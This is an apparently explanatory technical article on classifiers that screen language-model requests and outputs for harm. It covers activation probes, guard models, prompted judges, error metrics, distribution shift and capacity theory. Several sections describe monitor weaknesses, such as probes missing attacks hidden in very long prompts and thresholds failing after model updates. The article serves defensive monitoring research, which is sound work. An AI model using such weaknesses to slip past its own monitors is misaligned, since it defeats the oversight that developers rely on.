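# Overfitting and generalisation in classifiers that screen AI outputs and requests for harm

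## How harm-screening classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A harm-screening classifier estimates whether text entering or leaving a language model is harmful. Developers use these classifiers as a further line of defence because users keep finding rewordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The classifier also learns from labelled examples, so it may do well on text that resembles them and badly on anything else.

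How badly a classifier performs on new attacks depends in part on its capacity, meaning how many different ways of labelling the data its type of classifier can fit. In some settings, published measurements support the expectation that higher-capacity classifiers fit old attacks more closely and transfer worse to new ones. In other settings, they contradict it.

### From text to decision

A classifier together with the threshold at which it acts is a monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe one that screens requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Gemini splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are the activations. The monitor takes the activations X from one middle layer, combines them into a single number f(X),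 adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. Then it compares the score with a threshold τ:

flag = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, otherwise 0

Training determines f and b. Someone then sets the threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms. Moving the threshold changes the decisions but not what the classifier has learned. Pooling is the step that turns many tokens into one score.

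Developers choose what happens when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic blocks flagged requests to Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*. When a biology question to a later model, Claude Fable 5, is flagged, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A flag can also trigger a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, in which a classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to one that needs more. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm there uses only some extra computing time, whereas one at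 the last stage denies a user an answer.

Monitors also differ in which text they screen. Kramár and colleagues screen only requests. Cunningham and colleagues built a system that scores the response alongside the request, as the model writes it, because some harmful responses look innocent on their own. Most published experiments cover only requests, and their results may not carry over to responses.

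### Three kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on the internal activations of the monitored model. In its simplest, linear form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. The monitored model has to compute those activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The probe's capacity comes from its weights, and this one has fewer than 200,000. A developer can increase that capacity by changing the feature map, the function that turns activations into the quantities that the probe weighs and adds up.

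A guard model is a separate language model that a developer fine-tunes (trains further) to label text as harmful or harmless. It takes text as input, not activations, so one guard model can monitor many different models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The main version was trained on more than 1.19 million samples and labels requests or finished responses, while another version labels each token of a response as it is generated. Fine-tuning can change all of a guard model's parameters, so it has far more capacity than a probe. But it has already been trained on general language, so it does not have to learn what words mean from the harm labels alone.

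The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general language model that receives the text along with an instruction to decide whether it is harmful, without being trained for the task. Kramár and colleagues used several Gemini models as judges and took the written verdict as the decision, with no threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead obtained a score by comparing the probabilities that the judge gave to two possible continuations, one for each verdict. (Their target was high-stakes situations, such as a user seeking medical advice, and not harm as such.) The idea of capacity is a little awkward to apply to a judge, because an enormous number of parameters shapes its answer but training does not adjust them to the harm labels. Only the wording of the prompt, or a threshold if there is one, can be fitted to the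 examples. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

A judge has to run a large model over every text. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than 1/10,000 of the compute of language models doing the same work. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that theirs use about a millionth of the compute of mid-sized prompted and fine-tuned models that perform roughly as well. Both figures assume that the monitored model is already running, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute.

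### Counting the errors

A monitor can err by letting a harmful text through or by flagging a harmless one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example of a false alarm from the week of Fable 5's launch, when the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, accepting that this would cause many such errors.

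Recall is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Each is calculated from only one class of text, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, depends heavily on how common harm is. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is close to zero if either P or R is.

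Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses, 100 of them are harmful, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. F1 is about 0.018. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.0%, but a monitor that never flags anything would reach 99.99%.

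On a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, the same monitor raises 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 98.9%. Because precision depends on how much of the data is harmful, *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial moderation service, calculates it for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as on its balanced sets. The effect also appears on real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites measurements on user requests, perhaps a few percent of them harmful, where the smallest Qwen3Guard had 11.4% precision and a Polish guard model had 77.7%. The paper's own test sets are between 44% and 100% harmful, and on sets like those a detector that flags a lot of text scores well. A ranking of monitors on one kind of data is a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

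Some commercial services return a verdict but no score, and *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, gives this as a reason for reporting only recall, false-positive rate and F1. Classifiers that return a score can also be measured by AUC, the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC does not depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing classifiers but rather misleading about how they will behave in use.

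The fast screening stage in *CT0* (2026), a cybersecurity system, shows how much the threshold can matter. It takes about 8 milliseconds per request and has an AUC of 0.966 on a set of adversarial requests. With the threshold at 0.3, it catches 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises these rates to 95.5% and 16.2% but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the classifier is the same.

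A classifier with a high AUC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch at the low false-positive rates deployed monitors need. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model in the comparison. Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate overall but had lower recall at strict false-positive rates. Which monitor is better can therefore depend on how many false alarms the developer will accept.

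### Overfitting

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the classifier's weights on the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the classifier and to set the threshold. They should not use the test set for any of these choices, so that it gives an unbiased estimate of the final classifier's performance. If the test examples come from the same sources as the training data, the test is called in-distribution.

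A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples, such as a mislabelled item or the phrasing of one request, that do not recur in fresh examples even from the same source. An ordinary in-distribution test set is enough to detect this, because the error is low on the training set and noticeably higher on the test set. Overfitting is more likely when the model has more capacity, and less likely with more training data or with regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, such as those with large weights.

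### What changes after deployment

An ordinary test set cannot detect the effect of a distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained a monitor and the data it meets later. Several things can change:

| What changes | A harmless example |
|---|---|
| Topic | The training requests concern cooking, and a user asks about gardening. |
| Attack family (the general technique behind a group of harmful inputs) | The training requests ask for a secret recipe outright, and a new one asks for it as part of a bedtime story. |
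| Source or format | The training texts are chat messages, and the new text is a spreadsheet. |
| Length | A one-line question about pasta arrives at the end of a 300-page cookbook. |
| Definition of harm | "You silly goose" is fine under one platform's rules and an insult under another's. |
| Underlying model | "What is bread?" goes to an updated model and produces different activations. |

Changing the definition of harm can worsen a monitor's results even when the texts it screens stay the same. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which a developer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team report that the 8-billion-parameter version, when classifying requests, has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.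 The model and the texts are the same in both modes, so the gap of more than 12 points on each benchmark comes entirely from how "controversial" is counted.

Guard models may be hard to adapt to a new policy once trained. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on social media posts under Bluesky's policy. A Llama guard model often failed to flag targeted insults that the policy prohibits, while a general Llama model given the same policy flagged them. Developers can instead retrain the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful biology for Fable 5's classifier, retrained it on new data, and found in its own tests that about 85% of the biology fallbacks disappeared.

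Updating a model mainly causes problems for probes, because they depend on its activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the activations that two open models produced for requests, froze the probes, and then altered the models. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of cases after the weights were stored at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Retraining the probe on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but represented differently.

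A classifier's false-positive rate can rise sharply even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of request-screening probes for a 1% false-positive rate, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while the underlying model changed. In the worst case the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but many harmless requests now score above the old threshold. In the example of a million responses, the worst-case increase would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

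### Passing one test and failing the other

A monitor can fail badly under distribution shift without overfitting, though both problems make it do worse on new data than its developer hoped. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 passes over their training data and saw no overfitting, or only a mild amount, on their validation sets. Yet one of their probes, which uses learned weights to set how much each token counts, missed 87.88% of attacks inside very long prompts, a type absent from its training data, compared with 9.98% of short attacks, a type it was trained on.

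There is no sign that reducing capacity, the natural remedy for overfitting, would have worked here. The plain linear probe missed 99.13% of the long-prompt attacks, though this is not a clean test of capacity because that probe also pools its tokens differently, by simple averaging. The richer type of probe missed only 1.34% once its training data included long prompts, which suggests that it had the capacity to recognise these attacks but had lacked the examples.

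Other failures under shift come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training sources but not in new ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and that the rating changed when they removed the word "emergency". That word was presumably associated with high stakes in the training sources. If so, the shortcut would still work on fresh examples from those sources, and testing on a whole dataset left out of training would be more likely to expose it.

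## Feature maps: how a classifier becomes more expressive

Most probes that read a single activation vector compute their score with the same formula:

s = w·φ(h) + b

Here h is the activation vector, a list of D numbers; φ is the feature map; w holds one weight for each quantity φ produces; and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns s = 0 into a score of 0.5. The probes below differ mainly in their choice of φ.

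Each token in a text has its own activations, so the developer must first choose how to compute h from them. To screen requests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations over all of a request's tokens, while *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of the user's message. The calculations below use D = 5,000, slightly less than the 5,376 of Gemma 3 27B.

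### The linear probe

In a linear probe φ(h) is simply h, so the formula becomes:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀h₅₀₀₀ + b

Training fits 5,000 weights and the constant. The vectors with s = 0 form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line in a plane, and the classifier labels everything on one side of it harmful. Each score is easy to explain, because the first activation contributes exactly w₁h₁, the second w₂h₂, and so on.

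The argument for using only a linear probe is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent many high-level concepts as single directions in the space of activations. If harmfulness is one of these directions, a probe only needs to compute a weighted sum of the activations. Oldfield and colleagues argue for richer probes, citing growing evidence that some concepts lack this simple structure.

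A linear probe cannot treat a feature as a bad sign in one context and a good sign in another, because raising h₁ by one always adds w₁ to the score, whatever the other activations are.

### What a product term can separate

Suppose the activations contain only two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the user wants to stop something and 0 if the user wants to start it. The second, x₂, is 1 if that thing is a hazard and 0 if it is a safeguard.

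| Request | x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start the sprinklers" | 0 | 0 | Harmless | −0.5 |
| "Start a fire" | 0 | 1 | Harmful | 0.5 |
| "Stop the sprinklers" | 1 | 0 | Harmful | 0.5 |
| "Stop a fire" | 1 | 1 | Harmless | −0.5 |

This pattern is called exclusive or, because a request is harmful when exactly one of the two features is 1. A linear probe with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b cannot reproduce it. To score both harmful requests above zero, the probe needs w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To score both harmless requests below zero, it needs b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two results contradict each other, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b work.

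Adding a single product term, x₁x₂, fixes this. The product is 1 only for "Stop a fire", where its term cancels the contributions of the separate features. The score in the last column is therefore positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones.

Real activations contain more features than this. After many layers of processing, a language model may already have computed a third feature that means roughly "this would cause damage", and a linear probe that read this feature would not need products. How much a richer feature map helps therefore depends on which features the monitored model has already computed, and we can't determine that by algebra.

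A quadratic probe adds a product for every pair of activations:

s = b + w·h + Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

A probe built on the last term is usually called a bilinear probe. The term has 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million weights. Almost half are redundant, since h₁h₂ and h₂h₁ are the same number, but about 12.5 million distinct products remain.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield and colleagues extend the quadratic probe to products of three or more activations. Up to degree n, the score of their truncated polynomial classifier is

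sₙ = b + w·h + Q₂(h) + Q₃(h) + … + Qₙ(h)

where Qₖ(h) is a weighted sum of all products of k activations. The cubic term, for example, is

Q₃(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼₗhᵢhⱼhₗ

"Truncated" means that a developer can train a polynomial of degree N and then compute only its first n terms. With n = 1, the classifier is a linear probe.

Written out in full, each extra degree multiplies the number of weights by 5,000. The cubic term alone would have 125 billion, more than four times as many as the parameters of Gemma 3 27B itself. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building each term from a small number R of directions, which is the rank of the term:

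Qₖ(h) = λ₁(u₁·h)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·h)ᵏ + … + λ_R(u_R·h)ᵏ

Each direction u is a list of 5,000 numbers. The probe takes the weighted sum u·h, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by a coefficient λ. Every term has its own set of directions and coefficients. Multiplying out the powers gives products of every combination of k activations, so all the interactions are still present, but training can no longer set the weight of each one separately.

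In the fire example, one direction is enough. With u = (1, −1), λ = 1 and k = 2, the term is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they agree. Subtracting 0.5 gives the scores in the table.

A rank-64 term has 320,064 parameters whatever its degree, made up of 64 directions with 5,000 weights each and 64 coefficients. The count doesn't grow with degree because the factorisation is symmetric, meaning that each product in a degree-k term uses the same direction k times. An ordinary low-rank factorisation uses k different directions, so a cubic term would have 960,064 parameters. It would also keep six separate weights for the six orders in which the same three activations can be multiplied. The symmetric version has fewer parameters but restricts the classifier, since 64 directions cannot reproduce an arbitrary table of 25 million weights.

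The polynomial form also makes it possible to calculate how much each pair of activations added to a score. Oldfield and colleagues did this for a request for nuclear bomb instructions, which scored 18.11 with the linear and quadratic terms. Two of the most influential pairs added only 0.005 each. The explanation is exact, but the researchers acknowledge that a person would struggle to make sense of it because it is spread over so many pairs.

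#### Training one degree at a time

If a developer trained the whole polynomial at once, there would be no guarantee that its first two or three terms worked without the rest. Oldfield and colleagues therefore train the terms in order:

1. They fit w and b as an ordinary linear probe.
2. They freeze w and b, add Q₂, and train only the directions and coefficients of Q₂.
3. They freeze Q₂ as well, add Q₃ and train that, and continue in the same way up to degree 5.

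At degree k, training minimises the average over all examples of

−[y ln pₖ + (1 − y) ln(1 − pₖ)], with pₖ = σ(sₖ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is close to zero when the score pₖ is close to the correct label, and very large when the probe is confidently wrong. Since sₖ includes all the frozen terms, each new term only has to correct what the earlier ones got wrong.

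The result is five classifiers nested in one, and a developer can add a sixth degree later without changing them. But the early terms stay fixed while the later ones are trained, so the finished polynomial may fit its training data less closely than one whose terms are all trained together.

#### Early exit

The simplest way to use the nested classifiers is to choose one degree for all requests, based on how much computation the developer can spare. With early exit, the degree depends on the request. The probe computes the linear score first and stops if σ(s) is at most δ or at least 1 − δ, where the developer sets δ between 0 and 0.5. Otherwise it adds the quadratic term and checks again, continuing up to the highest degree if needed.

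Suppose δ is 0.1. A request with a linear score of s = 3 has σ(s) = 0.95, so the probe stops there. One with s = 1 has σ(s) = 0.73, which is in the uncertain band, so the probe computes the quadratic term. If that term raises s to 2.5, σ(s) is 0.92 and the probe stops at degree 2. With δ = 0.5 the probe would always stop after the linear term, and with δ = 0 it would always compute the whole polynomial. The two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues works on the same principle, but here all the stages belong to a single probe.

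The uncertain band is centred on 0.5, which suits the paper's monitor because it flags requests that score above 0.5. A monitor that has to keep false alarms rare might use a threshold of 0.95. With δ = 0.1, a request that scored 0.92 after the linear term would then pass without further checks, although the next term might have taken it over the threshold. The developer would need to shift the band to surround the threshold.

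### Feature maps learned from data

A two-layer neural probe does not start from a fixed list of products. It learns its feature map:

φ(h) = ReLU(Ah + a)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the table A, together with its constant in a, forms a hidden unit, in effect a small linear probe whose output counts only when it is positive. The weights w then combine the hidden units into a score. Two units are enough for the fire example, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5 again gives the scores in the table. The boundary between harmful and harmless consists of flat pieces joined at angles, and more hidden units allow more pieces. Fomin's neural probe has 512 of them. Oldfield and colleagues chose the number of units to give their neural probes about as many parameters as the polynomials. This gave 257 units for a polynomial of degree 5.

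Fitting φ along with w makes training less predictable. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which any sound training procedure will find. The result for a neural probe or a low-rank polynomial depends partly on its random starting weights. Oldfield and colleagues trained each of their models five times for this or a similar reason.

The two forms also behave differently far from the training data. Doubling every activation multiplies a fifth-degree term by 32, while the output of a ReLU probe roughly doubles. On an unusual text, the highest-degree terms could therefore far outweigh the others. Oldfield and colleagues rescale the activations before training, which keeps the training examples within a moderate range but does not limit the size of the activations a new attack produces.

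#### Sparse-autoencoder features

A developer can also borrow a feature map from a network trained for another purpose, such as a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without harm labels. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are nonzero for any one text, and reconstructs the original vector from them. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, whereas a single activation usually mixes several.

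Fomin uses an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The formula is much like the neural probe's, and a function such as ReLU sets most of the features to zero. But the autoencoder stays frozen, and the probe learns only w, which has one weight per feature.

The capacity of such a probe is hard to compare with that of a neural one. The harm labels don't affect the features, which limits what the probe can fit. But the probe has 131,072 weights, and Fomin's whole collection contains about 105,000 labelled texts. When weights outnumber examples, a linear classifier can usually reproduce any labelling of the training set, even a random one, unless something constrains it.

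One way to limit a classifier's capacity is to use only a few of the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes probes that use 1, 20 or 100 features to classify texts by sentiment or topic. Each probe uses the features for which firing or not firing carries the most information about the label. This selection depends on the labels, so a probe with 20 features picked from thousands of candidates has somewhat more capacity than its 20 weights suggest.

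#### Several hyperplanes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes probes that score each token of a model's response. The researchers use these scores to fine-tune the model towards harmless or honest behaviour, but the same probes could serve as monitors. The feature map is φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), as in a neural probe, with a penalty that keeps most of the features at zero. The larger change is that the probe has K hyperplanes, each with its own weights and constant:

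zₖ(h) = wₖ·φ(h) + bₖ, for k = 1, …, K

It flags a token if the largest of these scores is above zero. The main version has K = 16, so a token counts as harmless only if it is on the safe side of all 16 hyperplanes. The region they enclose is a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

Chen, As and Krause (2025) proposed this design in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* and trained theirs on activations from responses and from question-and-answer pairs. They intended different hyperplanes to learn to detect different kinds of harm. Taking a maximum makes the probe more expressive even when φ(h) = h. In the fire example, the lines x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 = 0 and x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 = 0 enclose a strip that contains both harmless requests and neither of the harmful ones. But a region enclosed this way never has a dent or a hole, so without a nonlinear feature map the probe cannot flag a vector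 directly between two harmless ones.

Training requires a harmless token to score below −1 on every hyperplane and a harmful one to score above 1 on at least one, and the loss grows with the size of any shortfall. Chen and colleagues first assign each harmful example to the hyperplane that gives it the highest score. They then move randomly chosen examples to other hyperplanes that also flag them, keeping a move only if it spreads the examples more evenly. With 16 hyperplanes, they stop when the spread is as even as if four hyperplanes had shared all the examples equally. Even so, many hyperplanes rarely fired on the training data, so the number of hyperplanes, K, overstates the capacity in use.

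### How many parameters each form has

The table gives the number of parameters that training must fit for a 5,000-dimensional activation vector, leaving out the constant b.

| Form | Parameters to fit |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,000 |
| Full quadratic term | 25,000,000 |
| Full cubic term | 125,000,000,000 |
| One added degree at rank 64 | 320,064 |
| Truncated polynomial of degree 5 at rank 64 | about 1.29 million |
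| Neural probe with 512 hidden units | about 2.56 million |
| Linear probe on 131,072 frozen autoencoder features | 131,072 |
| Sparse ReLU map with 16,384 features and 16 hyperplanes | about 82.2 million |

The 16,384 features in the last row are the number that Chen and colleagues use.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to capacity, because they take no account of how training restricts the parameters. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more direct check. They train a probe a second time on a control task, in which the labels are random. Any success on the control task comes from the probe's own capacity to fit labels, since the activations contain no real pattern to find. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

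selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that if selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the activations represent the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang studied grammatical properties such as parts of speech, but a developer could run a similar check on a harm probe by shuffling the labels.

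### Reducing capacity without changing the form

A developer can keep an expressive feature map and still limit what training does with it. An L2 penalty adds a cost to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights:

total loss = error on the examples + α(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Training then favours a large weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Fitting a pattern across thousands of examples reduces the error enough, but fitting a coincidence in two or three seldom does. A quadratic probe with this penalty can still represent exclusive or, but training will give the product a large weight only if enough examples support it. Fomin fits the linear probes with an L2 penalty. The standard software sets the penalty's strength with a parameter C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Fomin sets C to 1, and Oldfield and colleagues try six values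 between 0.001 and 100.

Weight decay has a similar effect. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty under gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. The two differ somewhat under algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight separately, such as the one Oldfield and colleagues use for their nonlinear probes.

Dropout sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, and all of them are active after training. A probe trained this way cannot depend on one unit or a fragile combination of several, because any of them may be missing at the next step. Fomin uses a dropout rate of 10% in the neural probe. For the polynomial classifier, Oldfield and colleagues apply dropout to the outputs of the lower-degree terms while training a higher-degree one, and try rates of 0, 20% and 50%.

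A rank limit restricts the weights more rigidly. Hewitt and Liang replace a large table of weights with the product of two narrow ones, so the probe must compress the activations into a few numbers before classifying them. They settled on 10 numbers for parts of speech. The rank R restricts the truncated polynomial in the same way. Lowering R from 64 to 32 halves the parameters of each added degree to 160,032, but the polynomial keeps its degree and can still include every product.

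Early stopping ends training when results on the validation set no longer improve. The weights of a neural probe usually start small and grow as training continues, so stopping early keeps the probe closer to a simple function. Chen and colleagues use this method against overfitting. The step-by-step training of a truncated polynomial allows a second version of it, in which the developer stops adding degrees when the latest one no longer helps. (Early exit is a different thing, since it saves computation after deployment and does nothing to the weights.)

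The right strength of regularisation depends on the data. Oldfield and colleagues trained on a dataset of 86,800 requests, and they expect both polynomial and neural probes to need more regularisation on a small dataset. They chose their settings on a random 20% of the same dataset. This favours settings that work best on familiar attacks, but stronger or weaker regularisation may work better on attacks from a new source.

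## What theory says about capacity and changed data

Learning theory, the mathematics of how well classifiers do on unseen examples, has several measures of a probe's capacity. Most of its results assume that new texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. Under that assumption, a very large probe can do well or badly, depending mostly on how large its weights are. Fewer results cover changed data, and they do not settle whether a higher-capacity probe transfers worse.

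### Why even a linear probe can overfit

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit even random labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings it can fit on larger training sets. His count applies to points in general position, which means that they have no special alignments: no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For N such points in D dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

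C(N, D) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D) ]

N texts can be labelled in 2ᴺ ways. If N is at most D + 1, the formula gives exactly 2ᴺ, so the probe can fit every labelling. With 5,000 activations, the probe can fit any labelling of up to 5,001 texts.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling that some hyperplane already separates, and add a new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If not, the point can only go in one class, and the old labelling gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, D−1). Therefore

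C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

and repeating this step leads to the sum above. (Orhan counts hyperplanes through the origin. The probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension.)

For example, the four requests about fires and sprinklers are four points in two dimensions, so a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it cannot fit are exclusive or (XOR) and its opposite. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third dimension lets the probe fit all 16.

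In 5,000 dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit drops suddenly at about twice the number of weights:

| Training texts | Share of all labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 100% |
| 9,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 51% |
| 11,000 | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

If someone labelled 10,000 texts by tossing a coin, a linear probe would have about an even chance of fitting every label, but would still be right only half the time on new texts.

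Real activations may not be in general position. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points from a bell-shaped distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one. But the activations for requests written from the same template could lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. When points are not in general position, a probe can fit fewer labellings, and the exact number is harder to work out. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) is about such cases. If the activations lie only near the surface, the number of labellings the probe can fit doesn't change, but fitting arbitrary labels takes very large weights.

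### Bounds that count parameters

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. By Cover's count, a linear probe has VC dimension D + 1, which is 5,001 here. A full quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list of features, and *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) uses this equivalence for polynomials of any degree. The quadratic probe's features are the 5,000 activations and their 12,502,500 distinct products, including squares. Adding one for the constant gives a VC dimension of 12,507,501.

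The classical bound uses this number to limit how far the true error can exceed the training error. If d is the VC dimension and m the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √{ [ d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ] / m }

Apart from the logarithms, the gap grows as √(d/m). For a linear probe with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root in the full formula is 1.09. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 20 million examples. For the quadratic probe, √(d/m) is about 35, and the full formula doesn't apply with so few examples.

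The bound is this weak because it has to hold for every possible distribution of texts and every labelling rule, not simply because of careless arithmetic. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, cites the theorem that the VC dimension determines, up to constant factors, how many examples a learner needs in this worst case. 37steps, in its pattern recognition article *curse of dimensionality*, objects that these theories treat all labellings as equally probable. That describes Cover's count better than the VC bound, but the practical complaint is fair. A developer has one collection of texts whose labels mostly follow their meaning, and a guarantee that also covers labels assigned at random will be far too cautious.

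### Bounds that use the margin

A different kind of bound ignores the number of weights and looks at how clearly the probe separates the examples. Suppose that no activation vector is longer than R and that w has length 1. The margin of a training text is then its distance from the hyperplane, counted as negative if the text is on the wrong side. For a margin γ that the developer chooses in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

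true error ≤ share of training texts with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

The number of dimensions no longer appears in the bound. (The constant b counts as one more weight, on an activation that is always 1.) With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.21 if R is 10 times γ, and to 0.09 if R is 4 times γ. If R is 50 times γ, they exceed 1 and the bound is useless again.

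If a developer scales every activation vector to length 1, the vector of all 25 million products hᵢhⱼ also has length 1, because the sum of hᵢ²hⱼ² over all pairs is (h₁² + h₂² + …)², which equals 1. A quadratic probe on those products therefore gets the same generalisation guarantee as a linear probe with the same margin, although its VC dimension is about 2,500 times as large. Whether it achieves the same margin depends on the data.

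Margins also separate real patterns from coincidences. A probe may fit 5,001 random labels, but usually only with a hyperplane that passes extremely close to many of the points. An L2 penalty discourages such solutions because it favours small weights. The size of a text's score is its distance from the hyperplane multiplied by the length of the weight vector w, so when the weights are small, only texts far from the boundary get clear scores.

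### Having more weights than examples

The traditional advice is to stop adding capacity when the error on new data begins to rise. For some models, the error falls again as capacity grows further, a pattern known as double descent.

Least-squares regression with random features shows how this happens. It predicts numbers rather than classes, but its error can be calculated exactly. Suppose there are m = 10,000 examples, the D features are independent and have equal variance, and the labels contain random noise. With fewer features than examples, the noise adds on average D/(m − D − 1) times its variance to the squared error on new data. With more features than examples, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. If training picks the one with the smallest weights, the noise adds on average m/(D − m − 1) times its variance.

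| Features, D | Error added by label noise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 9,900 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 101 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |

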